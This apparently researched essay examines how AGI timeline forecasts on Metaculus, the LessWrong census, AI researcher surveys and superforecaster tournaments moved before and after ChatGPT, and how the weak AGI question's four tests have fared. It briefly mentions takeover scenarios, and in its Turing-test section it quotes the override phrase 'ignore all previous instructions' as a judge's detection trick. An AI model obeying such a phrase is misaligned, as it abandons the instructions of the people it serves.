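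That reply may not go far enough, because success at one step is also evidence that the authors were too pessimistic about the others. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they misjudged the whole subject and that every step is really 90% likely. In that case, the chance of all ten steps succeeding is 35%. Multiplying this by the 10% chance that they were wrong adds 3.5 percentage points to the total, nearly nine times the original estimate. A forecaster who allows for this can still think transformative AGI by 2043 is unlikely, but would find it hard to justify a figure below 1%.

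The essay is also less sceptical about AGI than its title suggests. The first row of its table gives a 60% chance that the algorithms will exist by 2043, and multiplying the first two rows gives 24%. Most of the remaining doubt concerns cost, robots, factories and politics. A LessWrong user who expected a machine to match people at intellectual work by 2040 could accept much of the table. The essay is a stronger argument against the view that such machines would take over most jobs soon afterwards.

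### Sound updating

People who defended the change in expectations pointed to how little the public could check before ChatGPT. An anonymous commenter on Leong's post recalled that news about AGI used to have the same breathless tone as cryptocurrency scams. The commenter argued that only direct use let people distinguish GPT-4, which worked, from IBM's Watson, a heavily advertised AI system that "evidently did not".

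Using a language model can change someone's expectations much more than reading publicity about it. Suppose someone in 2021 thinks there is a 20% chance that language models work as well as their makers say. Excited articles appear whether or not the models work, so reading one should barely change that estimate. But suppose the person tries a model, and a good model would pass their tests 90% of the time and a poor one 10% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds by nine, from 1:4 to 9:4, which raises the probability from 20% to 69%.

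ChatGPT could give users new evidence about AI even if it was only a new interface to an old model. The public could already use GPT-3, but getting good replies took skill at writing prompts. *Updating my AI timelines* describes trying several versions without ever becoming good at this, so the replies were often incoherent. ChatGPT removed the need for that skill. The post attributes its update to "my own prior state of ignorance" and not to major new abilities in the model.

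This evidence is harder to connect to AGI. The same author had believed that language models would struggle with long chains of reasoning, where one mistake can ruin everything that follows. Using the models suggested that such reasoning was no harder for them than tasks they were already learning, such as summarising a document. Other reasons for the update had little to do with ChatGPT. The author had built a forecasting model with a median of 2037 and had cut the expected regulatory delay from 20 years to between three and ten. The author also took more seriously the possibility that companies would soon spend $10 billion or more on training, but was not sure this would happen within ten years. The overall median for transformative AI was still about 2047, so a sound update did not have to produce a forecast only a few years away.

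In a long exchange under the post, a reader who put significant weight on AGI never arriving complained that GPT could not even order a USB stick online. The reader expected AI to stay in a "twilight of almost working", good for short tasks but not for anything long or unsupervised. Daniel Kokotajlo expected an AI to manage the USB order by 2024, and asked the reader to criticise a story he had written in 2021 about the next five years of AI. After some argument the reader accepted most of the story, apart from its economic effects, but did not see why the world it described in 2026 should lead to AGI in 2027. Kokotajlo answered that the coding and research assistants of 2026 could automate large parts of AI research, which would bring the next advances faster. The only important skill he could think of that might still be missing was controlling robots in messy places, and he did not think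 AI needed that to speed up research.

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT, and gave the public a second piece of evidence. It was a better test of forecasts than ChatGPT because people could say beforehand what they expected. *Updating my AI timelines*, from December 2022, already tried to allow for a "very impressive" GPT-4. Anyone who did this well had less reason to change their forecast when GPT-4 arrived than someone who had assumed progress would stop at ChatGPT.

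### "Update all the way"

The anonymous commenter on Leong's post kept coming across a saying based on this idea, "if you are going to update update all the way". People used it to criticise forecasts that got shorter with every release. They argued that anyone who understood GPT-3 in 2020 should have expected GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and shortened their timeline then.

People should not wait for evidence they can already predict before changing their beliefs. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith (2023) makes this case about the danger from AI rather than its arrival date. He had noticed that people grew more worried each time they used a new model, even when its improvement should not have surprised them. He thought they believed in AI progress only abstractly until they saw the result. He argues that people who expect GPT-5 to frighten them should be as frightened now, because a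 rational person's beliefs already account for expected evidence. By the same reasoning, someone who was sure in 2022 that GPT-4 would be excellent made a mistake if they moved their AGI forecast ten years closer when it proved to be.

However, the saying applies only to people who had the evidence and understood it, and many did not. Most of the public had never used GPT-3. A reader of Carlsmith's essay recalled that even people who followed the research could reasonably reach the wrong conclusion. In 2018 OpenAI reported that the computation used to train the largest models was doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate, a single training run would cost about a trillion dollars by 2025. Some people concluded that growth must soon stop, and that an AI winter would follow unless AGI came first. But the doubling time was probably six to ten months, and later research found that extra computation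 improved models more than people had thought. Someone who updated "all the way" on the public figures of 2018 could have arrived at a longer timeline.

The saying also gives no stopping point. A commenter on Leong's post extended a straight line through the falling Metaculus forecasts to find when the predicted date of AGI would meet the current date. Using only forecasts made since the start of 2022, the answer was Halloween 2023. AGI did not arrive then, so people were right not to extrapolate the trend that far.

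### Still too slow

Other critics thought forecasters had changed their predictions too little and too late. They thought even people accused of hype had underestimated what AI would achieve, and that each new release forced them to make revisions that the evidence they had already supported.

The charge was made before ChatGPT, in May 2022, when Eliezer Yudkowsky mocked Metaculus for moving its forecast sharply after DeepMind presented Gato. Jotto999 (2022) objected in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* that Yudkowsky implied he was the better forecaster without a track record to show it. Kokotajlo agreed that the record was missing but defended Yudkowsky's criticism of Metaculus, because Gato only combined components that researchers had published in the previous few years.

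David Johnston, a forecaster on that Metaculus question, moved his date from 2034 to 2026 after Gato was released. The question required one system to pass both language tests and a video-game test. He had thought AI might be able to do this long before anyone tried, and mainly doubted that anyone would bother to combine the two. Gato showed that a leading laboratory was interested, though he admitted that he also deferred somewhat to other users. A large change after an unsurprising technical result can therefore be reasonable if the forecast also depends on what people choose to build.

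Supporters of the "too slow" view also point to failed predictions by sceptics. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky about the future of AI, had expected machines to read Cyc, a large hand-built database of common knowledge, well before they could read ordinary human writing, but language models learned from ordinary writing. Hanson had also asked experts how far their fields had come towards human ability in 20 years, and Melanie Mitchell, who studies analogies, answered 5%. In 2022 Paul Christiano gave OpenAI's then-current model ten letter puzzles of the kind Mitchell used in her research, and it got nine right.

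Similar doubts apply to superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments and whose long timelines sceptics often cite. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* gives their estimates little weight. The superforecasters made these estimates in 2022, before ChatGPT, and their forecasts of computing power proved very wrong. They had also earned their reputations by forecasting near-term political events, which may be poor preparation for forecasting a new technology decades ahead.

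Hindsight makes this evidence look stronger than it is. Zack M. Davis pointed out in the discussion of Jotto999's essay that it is easy to explain afterwards why events surprised one's own side less. Christiano thought Yudkowsky had been right about some important things but wrong about others. In the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky had defended the possibility that a very small group could build an AI and quickly take over the world. Instead, AI became an industry of billion-dollar projects, and Davis later counted about 290 names in the credits for GPT-4.

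Kokotajlo's 2021 story predicted some developments too late and others too early. He expected AI to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, well in 2025, but Meta's program Cicero did so in 2022. He also conceded that he had overestimated how quickly AI propaganda would affect the public. This suggests that a forecaster can underestimate what AI will be able to do and overestimate how fast society will respond. These two predictions are too few to show whether forecasters were too slow overall.

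### Poorly measured

The last view is that people were arguing over forecasts that meant very little. Leong reported in March 2023 that Metaculus forecasts put "weak AGI" a little over two years away and AGI about ten years away, which he found concerning. Guy Raveh downvoted the post on the Effective Altruism Forum because he thought such forecasts were no more reliable than chance.

Gabriel Mukobi asked what "chance" meant. If it meant spreading the probability of AGI evenly over all future years, he thought Metaculus was obviously better. Raveh explained that he was thinking of two periods in which AGI might come, and that he would learn as much from a coin flip as from Metaculus about which was right.

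Vasco Grilo used Brier scores to compare two pooled forecasts, the community prediction and the Metaculus prediction, which gives more weight to users with good records. A forecast's Brier score is the squared difference between its probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and a person who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| Time before the question resolved | Number of AI questions | Community, all subjects | Community, AI | Metaculus prediction, AI |
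|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 0.092 | 0.198 | 0.128 |
| 1 month | 40 | 0.112 | 0.205 | 0.142 |
| 6 months | 21 | 0.127 | 0.240 | 0.119 |
| 1 year | 13 | 0.145 | 0.254 | 0.107 |
| 3 years | 1 | 0.133 | 0.292 | 0.007 |

The community was clearly worse on AI than on other subjects, and a year ahead it did no better than always saying 50%. But 13 questions are very few. If the community gives an event a 90% chance, the score is 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so one such result going the other way would change the average by 0.06. The Metaculus prediction did well on the same questions, so the site's users did have useful information. Raveh's claim is therefore too strong for forecasts a year ahead. These scores can't be used to judge his claim about AGI, since only one AI question had a forecast from even three years before it resolved.

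The AGI forecasts also conflicted with one another. A commenter on Leong's LessWrong post noticed that Metaculus forecasts put superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, about three and a half years after weak AGI, but put ordinary AGI about eight years after weak AGI. Superintelligence would therefore arrive before ordinary AGI. Another user replied that the questions had different criteria. This may explain part of the gap, and so may the different people answering each question, but it is hard to see how either could reverse the order. In a discussion of *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice*, a commenter noted that others had pointed out a similar inconsistency at least twice, but the forecasts had not been corrected. The commenter added that nobody had shown crowd forecasts to be valid over such long periods, especially for an event with no base rate, meaning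 no record of how often similar things happen.

Mukobi defended the forecasts more modestly, as rough averages of what informed people believed, and thought it useful to see how those beliefs changed. This seems right, and it suits the question of whether a community became more excited, because forecasts with a consistent error can still show a change in beliefs. But the comparison works only if the same people answer the same question throughout, and Erich Grunewald pointed out that the weak AGI question was really about four specific tests. A forecast for those tests could move a long way without anyone changing their mind about AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.

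Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disagreements about AGI depend more on beliefs about history and technological change than on technical facts. "Transformationalists" expect AGI to arrive and change society profoundly. The strong version of this view treats that outcome as inevitable, and the weak version treats it as likely. "Skeptics" doubt that AI will live up to such hopes. The two camps disagree about whether intelligence can exist without biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and what path technology follows over the long run.

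Ray Kurzweil believes that each technology grows quickly and then levels off, but that a steeper curve always follows, so overall progress keeps accelerating. Brooks sees a cycle of hype that has repeated throughout the 60-year history of AI. Someone who thinks like Kurzweil would see ChatGPT as the start of the next curve, while Brooks sees it as the top of the next cycle. Confidence in acceleration is much older than AI. In 1904, the historian Henry Adams inferred a law of accelerating progress from the growth of coal output, and he later predicted that the rate of progress would approach infinity by 2025 at the latest.

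Fisher and Severini explain well why the same chatbot persuaded some people and not others, but less well why anyone changed their mind. *Updating my AI timelines* was written by someone who presumably had much the same view of history in November and December 2022, but had learned that language models could reason better than expected. New evidence still matters, even if a person's beliefs about history may determine how much weight they give it.

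### Where the views part

The four views disagree partly about when forecasts moved and how far. If timelines had already shortened a lot before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, neither its popularity nor the public's first chance to test a chatbot can explain most of the change. What people were forecasting matters just as much. Someone predicting when a program will pass four tests and someone predicting when machines will do nearly all work for $25 an hour can give dates decades apart without disagreeing about the technology.

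Settling the dispute over "update all the way" also requires a standard for how a rational forecast changes. AI's achievements by December 2026 are direct evidence of whether people expected too much or too little. They are weaker evidence of whether those expectations were reasonable, since a forecast made in early 2023 could be right or wrong however carefully it was made.

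## How far forecasts moved, and how much came before ChatGPT

Metaculus users brought their forecasts for AGI forward by more than a decade between spring 2022 and spring 2023, and most of that change came before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The site has two main AGI questions. The weak AGI question asks when someone will announce the first "weakly general" AI, and the general AI question sets a stricter standard that includes skill with robots. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, a news article from spring 2023, gives the median forecasts on both questions for then and about a year earlier. Hadshar (2023), *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, gives them for 31 October 2022, thirty days before ChatGPT came out. The latest medians are from Metaculus in late October 2026.

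The table also includes four groups: AI researchers surveyed by the AI Impacts project, skilled forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the forecasting team Samotsvety, and LessWrong users who took the site's census. Each group answered a different question, so changes within a group are more informative than differences between groups. HLMI (high-level machine intelligence) means machines that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

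| When people forecast | Metaculus, weak AGI | Metaculus, general AI | Other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | | |
| August 2020 | about 2032 | | |
| October 2021 | about 2047 | | |
| Spring 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 | |
| Later in April 2022 | 2036 | | |
| June to August 2022 | | | AI researchers, HLMI: 2060 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | XPT superforecasters, "advanced AI": 2060 |
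| *30 November 2022* | *ChatGPT* | *ChatGPT* | *ChatGPT* |
| 21 January 2023 | | | Samotsvety, AGI: 2041 |
| Early 2023 | | | LessWrong census, singularity: 2043 |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | |
| October 2023 | | | AI researchers, HLMI: 2047 |
| December 2023 | | | LessWrong census, singularity: 2040 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | |

### How much of the fall came before ChatGPT

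Between spring 2022 and spring 2023, the general AI forecast moved 25.7 years earlier, and 17.0 years (66%) of that shift had occurred by 31 October 2022. The weak AGI forecast moved 16.8 years earlier, with 14.3 years (85%) of the shift occurring by the same date. Where a forecast gave only a year, such as 2040, these calculations use the middle of that year. Using January or December instead changes the shares by only a few percentage points.

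The spring 2023 readings are uncertain by a year or so. Leong's March figures work out to roughly 2025 for weak AGI and 2033 for AGI, while The Decoder reported January 2026 and October 2031. With Leong's figures, too, most of the shift toward earlier dates came before ChatGPT.

That leaves 8.7 years on the general question and 2.5 on the weak one. ChatGPT may not have caused all of this either, since the period includes November 2022, before its release, and the first weeks after GPT-4 came out. The Decoder called recent progress in language models the probable cause, and mentioned Microsoft researchers who had seen a "glimpse of AGI" in GPT-4.

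Counting years gives a lot of weight to changes in distant dates, though. Moving a forecast from 2057 to 2040 may take no more evidence than moving it from 2040 to 2031. An alternative is to measure the fraction of the remaining wait that disappeared. The forecast date for general AI was about 35 years away in spring 2022, about 18 at the end of October and about 8.5 in spring 2023, so the wait halved before ChatGPT and halved again afterwards. On the weak question, the wait fell from about 20.5 years to 5.7 and then to 2.8, so forecasters cut nearly three-quarters of it before ChatGPT and half of the remainder afterwards. By this measure, ChatGPT and GPT-4 together could account for about half of the change on the general question, but not for most of the change on the weak one.

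Neither ChatGPT's popularity nor the public's first chance to test a chatbot can therefore explain the whole fall. In spring and summer 2022, forecasters were reacting to announcements of models such as PaLM and Gato, which most of them could read about but not try. They may still have overreacted, but any overreaction began with these announcements, before ChatGPT was released.

### The swing from 2032 to 2047 and back

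The weak AGI forecast had given an early date once before. In early 2020, when about 20 people had answered the question, the forecast was 2050. By August 2020, two months after OpenAI presented GPT-3, it had fallen to about 2032. It then rose to about 2047 in October 2021.

The dates for this swing come from people who discussed the forecast in April 2022 and called it simply the Metaculus forecast for AGI. They must have meant the weak question, because one of them described it as four tasks for a single system. They also reported a recent fall from about 2042 to 2036, which matches The Decoder's starting date of October 2042 for the weak question, not mid-2057 for the general one.

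Much of the fall in 2022 undid an earlier rise. The weak forecast moved about 19 years earlier between October 2021 and October 2022, but the first 15 of those years only returned it to its low point of August 2020. From that low point to spring 2023, the forecast moved just 6.5 years earlier, and about four of those years, or 62%, came before ChatGPT. The share before ChatGPT is 88% if the change is measured from the October 2021 peak. The size of the fall depends heavily on the starting date, but most of it came before ChatGPT in both cases.

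Nobody in the discussion could explain the swing. One person wondered whether forecasters had lost confidence while OpenAI had not released GPT-4, then regained it when PaLM looked like its equal. A rise of 15 years in 14 months is a lot to attribute to GPT-4's absence, though updating in that way would be reasonable.

The forecast could also move quickly because a few new predictions were enough to move it. In one week of April 2022, when 298 people had answered, the median went from 2043 to 2039. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, and a commenter estimated that a question with *n* forecasters needs roughly √*n* new predictions before the community forecast changes substantially. For 298 forecasters this is about 17. Slightly fewer came in that week, equal to about 6% of the forecasters, and they moved the median by four years.

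The median soon reached 2036. Within a few days, about 60 people had joined the question, increasing the number of forecasters by a fifth. One commenter suspected that they had come because of alarm on LessWrong about the new papers and attention from a popular blog. The commenter could not tell whether the newcomers were updating thoughtfully or following the crowd, and pointed out that they had no money at stake in a forecast that would take years to settle.

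### New forecasters or changed minds

By the end of that burst, 354 people had answered the weak question. The Decoder counted 747 a year later, so 53% of them had joined since April 2022.

Newcomers on this scale can move a median a long way even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person names one year, and that a quarter of the 354 earlier forecasters and three-quarters of the 393 newcomers name a year before 2028. Then 51% of the whole group does, which puts the group's median in 2027. The earlier forecasters' own median could still be 2036, unchanged. The weighting on Metaculus would make the effect stronger.

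Some people, including David Johnston and the "No Buffer" post's author, changed their minds before ChatGPT, but the published median doesn't show how many forecasters did. Finding out would require comparing the earlier and later forecasts of people who made both.

### Metaculus since spring 2023

The forecasts stopped making large moves after spring 2023, judging by where they ended up. In late October 2026, the Metaculus forecast for general AI was 8 November 2030 (interquartile range 26 March 2028 to October 2036), about 11 months earlier than in spring 2023. The forecast for weak AGI was 3 September 2027 (range 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029), about 20 months later than in spring 2023.

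The general AI forecast did not drift back towards 2040 after spring 2023. This counts somewhat against the idea that ChatGPT and GPT-4 caused a passing excitement, since the forecast should have moved back if users had been carried away and then calmed down. However, the two readings are three and a half years apart and leave out everything in between, and newer AI systems gave forecasters other reasons to expect an early date. The number of forecasters had also grown again, to about 1,800 on the weak question and 1,900 on the general one, so most of those on the weak question had joined after spring 2023.

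The two forecasts are now much closer together. In spring 2022 the forecast date for general AI was nearly 15 years after the one for weak AGI, and in October 2026 it was just over three years after. Either forecasters came to expect a short step from weak to general AI, or people who expected one joined.

The lower end of the range for weak AGI was a month in the past, so a quarter of the forecast's probability was on dates that had already passed. Some users may not have updated old forecasts. Others may have thought that an existing system would qualify but that nobody had shown it yet.

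In October 2026, Metaculus forecasts still implied that superintelligent AI would arrive before general AI, an inconsistency that a LessWrong commenter had noticed in 2023. Metaculus put the first superintelligent AI 28.1 months after weak AGI, which it expected in September 2027. That gives January 2030, ten months before its date for general AI. Medians do not add up exactly, and only 357 people had answered the question about superintelligence, but a ten-month gap in the wrong direction suggests that the individual dates deserve less trust than their precision implies.

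### The LessWrong census

LessWrong users have run a census of the site on and off since 2009, in which respondents estimate the year by which the singularity will occur. The 2022 census opened on 30 January 2023, according to LessWrong's *Surveys*, a list of posts about surveys, so its answers came after ChatGPT's release. In *2022 Survey Results* (2023), the user Screwtape reports a median answer of 2043, with a lower quartile of 2035 and an upper quartile of 2060. These figures come from 132 answers, after Screwtape removed years in the past and years with more than four digits.

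The next census opened on 2 December 2023 and received 391 usable answers, with a median of 2040 and quartiles of 2033 and 2060. A year later the median was still 2040, with quartiles of 2032 and 2060, from 193 answers. The median of the site's census moved by only three years during 2023, a year that included GPT-4, the open letter and the rumours about OpenAI. Even that shift may be due to chance, which could produce a difference of up to about five years between two medians from samples of these sizes, given how widely the answers were spread.

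The much larger change came earlier. The median was 2067 in 2009 and 2080 in 2011. In 2016 it was still later than 2060, and more than three-quarters of respondents gave a year after 2043. Between the census of spring 2016 and that of early 2023, the median fell by at least 17 years. ChatGPT was available for only the last two months of this period, but without a good census in between, nobody can tell whether the median fell gradually or mostly at the end. The census stopped being yearly after 2016, and an attempt to revive it in 2020 drew just 61 people.

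In the weeks around ChatGPT's release, Niclas Kupper polled LessWrong users about AGI with Pol.is, a tool that lets people agree, disagree or pass on statements, or add their own, and groups those who vote similarly. *LessWrong Poll on AGI* (2022) reports early results in which most voters disagreed that AGI before 2030 was more than 50% likely. Voters split into two large groups over whether AGI before 2040 was more than 50% likely.

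*Poll Results on AGI* (2022) followed on 10 December, after 74 people had voted over a month. In one of the two groups, 90% thought AGI would more likely than not arrive before 2040. This group also tended to put the probability of an AI takeover above 15%, while the other group expected AGI later and worried less about a takeover. Kupper noted that ChatGPT came out after he sent out the poll, so some people voted before its release and some after. If voters were split almost evenly over 2040, their median forecast would be about 2040. If LessWrong users' median was already roughly that in November 2022, ChatGPT did not bring it forward from the 2060s. But the poll had few voters and asked about AGI rather than the singularity, and the published results do not give the sizes of the groups.

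The people who answered the censuses also changed from one to the next. Only 25% of respondents in early 2023 had taken an earlier census, and 31% in December 2023. In 2016, other websites shared the link and 3,083 people replied. Screwtape deliberately did not advertise the early 2023 census, which drew 186 people, most of them in the first week. He advertised the next one on podcasts, and LessWrong put up a banner for it. People who visit LessWrong every week may forecast earlier dates than people who left years ago, so the results could shift between censuses even if nobody changed their mind.

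Many of these people also expect the singularity to come later than AGI. The December 2023 census asked, apparently for the first time, when AI would be able to do the intellectual tasks that expert humans then did. The median answer was 2030, ten years before the same people's median for the singularity. Comparing a singularity date from one year with an AGI date from another can therefore suggest a ten-year shift even if forecasts did not change.

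### AI researchers moved later

The AI Impacts surveys are much larger. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports on 738 researchers who replied between 12 June and 3 August 2022 and 2,778 who replied between 5 and 24 October 2023. All had recently published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals. They gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2060 in the earlier survey and by 2047 in the later one. From 2016 to 2022, the date had moved by one year, from 2061 to 2060.

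AI researchers changed their forecasts after Metaculus users did. Google had presented PaLM and DeepMind had presented Gato before the 2022 survey opened. In the weeks after those announcements, the weak AGI forecast on Metaculus fell by years, but researchers as a group still gave almost the same date as in 2016. Their forecast moved only in the following 15 months, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. Either Metaculus users saw sooner that the new models were important, or they reacted to papers that researchers rightly considered ordinary progress. People who had worked with this technology for years also expected HLMI sooner after ChatGPT, so the change was not confined to excited newcomers.

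The 2023 survey drew on six conferences and journals instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the four additional ones held similar opinions to the rest, so the wider sample is unlikely to explain the 13-year shift. The shift was also too large to put down to chance.

Forecasts differed more between two forms of the question than between the two surveys. The researchers asked half the participants for the year by which HLMI would have a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. In 2023 the first group gave HLMI a 50% chance within 17 years, while the second group's answers implied 34 years. Even 34 years was less than the 37 years in the combined forecast of 2022, so the form of the question does not account for the change between the surveys.

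Participants' forecasts for smaller milestones moved far less. Both surveys asked about the same 32 tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a good high-school history essay. On average the expected date moved one year earlier, though for 11 tasks it moved later. Participants expected most of the tasks within ten years, so the dates had less room to move earlier. ChatGPT may also have changed participants' general impression of AI more than their view of what it would be able to do next.

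The forecast date for automating every occupation moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. That was still about 70 years after the date for HLMI, though the two concepts hardly differ. The 2016 forecast was 2136, so the date had moved 28 years later before it moved earlier. Because these forecasts are so unstable, the direction of the change is better evidence than its size.

The same result can sound large or small depending on the wording. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, gave a preliminary date of 2059 and described the timeline as about eight years shorter than in 2016. The forecast wait had fallen from 45 years to 37, but six of those eight years had passed since 2016, so the expected date was only two years earlier.

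### Asking the same people twice

An older study shows how badly comparisons between different groups can mislead. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which researchers who had not taken part before gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2060. Participants in the 2016 survey had given almost the same date, 2058, for high-level machine intelligence. But when the study resurveyed some of the 2016 participants, their combined forecast had moved 14 years later, from 2062 to 2076. Comparing the two separate groups did not reveal this change.

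Asking the same people twice removes the possibility that the group's forecast changed only because its members did. It is also more precise. Forecasts of AGI vary enormously between people, and someone who gives a late date once will probably give a fairly late one again. In a comparison of the same people, these lasting differences cancel out. If σ² is the variance of the answers on each occasion, *n* the number of people asked each time and *r* the correlation between a person's two answers, the variance of the change in the average is:

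different people: 2σ² / *n*

same people: 2σ²(1 − *r*) / *n*

If people's first and second answers have a correlation of 0.8, surveying the same people twice gives an estimate of the change with a fifth of the variance of one from two separate groups of the same size. A hundred people who answer twice therefore give as precise a result as two separate groups of 500. However, people who agree to answer again may be unusual, and some will stick to an old answer to appear consistent. The method also leaves out newcomers, who matter when measuring how the mood of a forum changed. Still, it is the strongest design available for testing whether ChatGPT changed people's minds.

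Ajeya Cotra's forecasts allow the same kind of comparison for a single person. Hadshar notes that her median for transformative AI moved from 2050 in 2020 to 2040 in 2022. She published the new date in August 2022, before ChatGPT. Because so many LessWrong users deferred to her, her update may have shifted other people's forecasts too. XPT teams cited her report in their discussions, and some gave other forecasts' recent moves to earlier dates as a reason to expect AI sooner.

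Samotsvety's forecasts come close to a proper before-and-after comparison. Eight of its forecasters met on 21 January 2023 to estimate when an AI would pass a demanding conversation test, and the team says nearly the same people had made its previous estimate a few months earlier. That estimate gave AGI a 32% chance by late 2042. The new estimates averaged 31% by 2030 and 63% by 2050. A straight line between these two points gives about 50% by late 2042, so the odds had roughly doubled, from about 1:2 to even. The average year for a 50% chance was 2041, but six of the eight forecasters named years from 2034 to 2039. The other two named 2050 and 2060, which raised the average.

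This is better evidence than the Metaculus median that individual forecasters changed their estimates around the time of ChatGPT, but eight people is a small sample, and the two estimates may have used slightly different definitions. The team gave several reasons for the change. Its members had spent longer on the subject and relied less on general rules for predicting unprecedented events. They had also used the latest AI systems a good deal, seen new products built on them, and read that Microsoft was negotiating to invest billions more in OpenAI. ChatGPT probably contributed to some of this, but the team did not say how much.

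The XPT is the other partial comparison. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, some on AI and others on subjects such as nuclear weapons and pandemics. Over four months, ending on 31 October 2022, they made forecasts, argued in teams and revised their numbers, with rewards for accuracy and good explanations. The experts' median date for "advanced AI" was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120.

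On the same day, the Metaculus median for general AI was 2040. The XPT question had easier criteria than the Metaculus one, so people with the same view of the technology should have given it an earlier date, but the superforecasters' date was 20 years later than the Metaculus median. The choice of forecasters therefore made a bigger difference than ChatGPT did in any series in the table, and a few dozen superforecasters joining Metaculus could have pushed its median later.

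Many of the participants filled in a follow-up survey between November 2022 and February 2023. Hadshar identifies one question that appeared in both surveys, about whether the world economy will grow by more than 15% in any year by 2100. Growth that fast would probably require transformative AI.

| Group | Tournament, up to October 2022 | Follow-up, November 2022 to February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.75% (34 people) | 3% (78 people) |
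| All experts | 16.9% (10 people) | 10% (58 people) |
| AI experts only | 25% (5 people) | 5% (23 people) |

The superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts. The experts' median fell, the opposite of what ChatGPT should have caused, but nearly six times as many experts answered the follow-up, so most of them had not forecast this question before. Some people replied before ChatGPT came out, and the follow-up offered no reward for accuracy. A deadline in 2100 is also a poor test of timelines, because someone who moved their date for AGI from 2060 to 2045 might give the same answer both times.

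The follow-up used a much stricter test for AGI than the tournament, so the superforecasters' lower probability does not necessarily mean they had become much more sceptical. In the tournament, they gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In the follow-up, they gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform the economy just as deeply.

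The superforecasters also contradicted themselves within the follow-up. They gave growth above 15% a 3.8% chance by 2070 but only a 3% chance by 2100, although the later deadline includes the earlier one. About 26% of them put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, yet 38% agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years. Among the experts, the figures were 36% and 61%. Both groups' answers differed more between these two wordings than the superforecasters' answers changed over the winter of ChatGPT's release on the one question they had seen before.

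## What would have counted as AGI

Wording affects both how people answer a survey and how a prediction is graded. A person who wrote in 2022 that AGI would exist by 2025 was right under some definitions and wrong under others, and few forum users said which definition they meant. The Metaculus questions are easier to grade because they have written criteria.

### The four tests of the weak AGI question

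A Metaculus user called Anthony opened the weak question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020), on 18 January 2020. The question is settled when a single AI system passes four tests that a typical college-educated person is supposed to find easy.

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, counted three of the four as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). The article summarizes his post on X and advises readers to check the claims against the original results.

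| Test | What the system must do | System in Mollick's count |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Reliably pass a test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, for a program that judges cannot tell from a person in typed conversation | GPT-4.5 |
| Winograd schemas | Score at least 90% on a robust version | GPT-3 |
| SAT mathematics | Reach the 75th percentile of students (600 points in 2016) from images of the exam pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | GPT-4 |
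| Montezuma's Revenge | Learn this video game from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play | none |

A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that readers resolve by common sense. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" means the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. Mollick's count is generous here, because GPT-3 did not pass this test. In OpenAI's own tests in 2020, it got about 78% on WinoGrande, a large and difficult set of such sentences. Later models did better and have probably passed since.

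GPT-4 scored at about the 90th percentile on the SAT in 2023, well above the required level. The limit on training data is harder to check because OpenAI does not disclose what it trains its models on.

The evidence on the Turing test is much better. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), judges exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time and then said which was the person. The participants, 126 students and 158 online workers, played 1,023 games of up to five minutes. Judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when it was told to act as an introverted young person who used slang, and 36% of the time without that persona. They chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, only 23% of the time, so they were not just guessing.

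GPT-4.5 therefore passed a Turing test, though perhaps not a Loebner-style one. Judges in past Loebner contests had asked Winograd questions, so Metaculus staff took the standard to mean an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. Jones and Bergen's judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The most accurate judges said something strange or typed a known trick such as "ignore all previous instructions", and someone who knew language models well would probably start with these tactics. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) also notes that these conversations lasted minutes and that the judges were strangers. It adds that experienced judges have done better in such tests, although Jones and Bergen found that knowing about language models had no consistent effect.

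A LessWrong post, *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), called this Turing test the hardest of the four tests because it was the only adversarial one. It may still be the hardest if the judges have to be well informed.

### Montezuma's Revenge and the one-system rule

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player collects keys and avoids traps in a pyramid of rooms. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) reports that a player can finish the first level after visiting 15 of its 24 rooms. A program that completes the level may therefore still fail the Metaculus test.

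*TopoExplore* (2026) compares two programs designed to explore such games. They reached the last of the 24 rooms in 60% and 62% of runs, and the successful runs took a median of 43 million and 42 million frames. The game shows 60 frames a second, so the limit of 100 hours is

100 × 3,600 × 60 = 21.6 million frames

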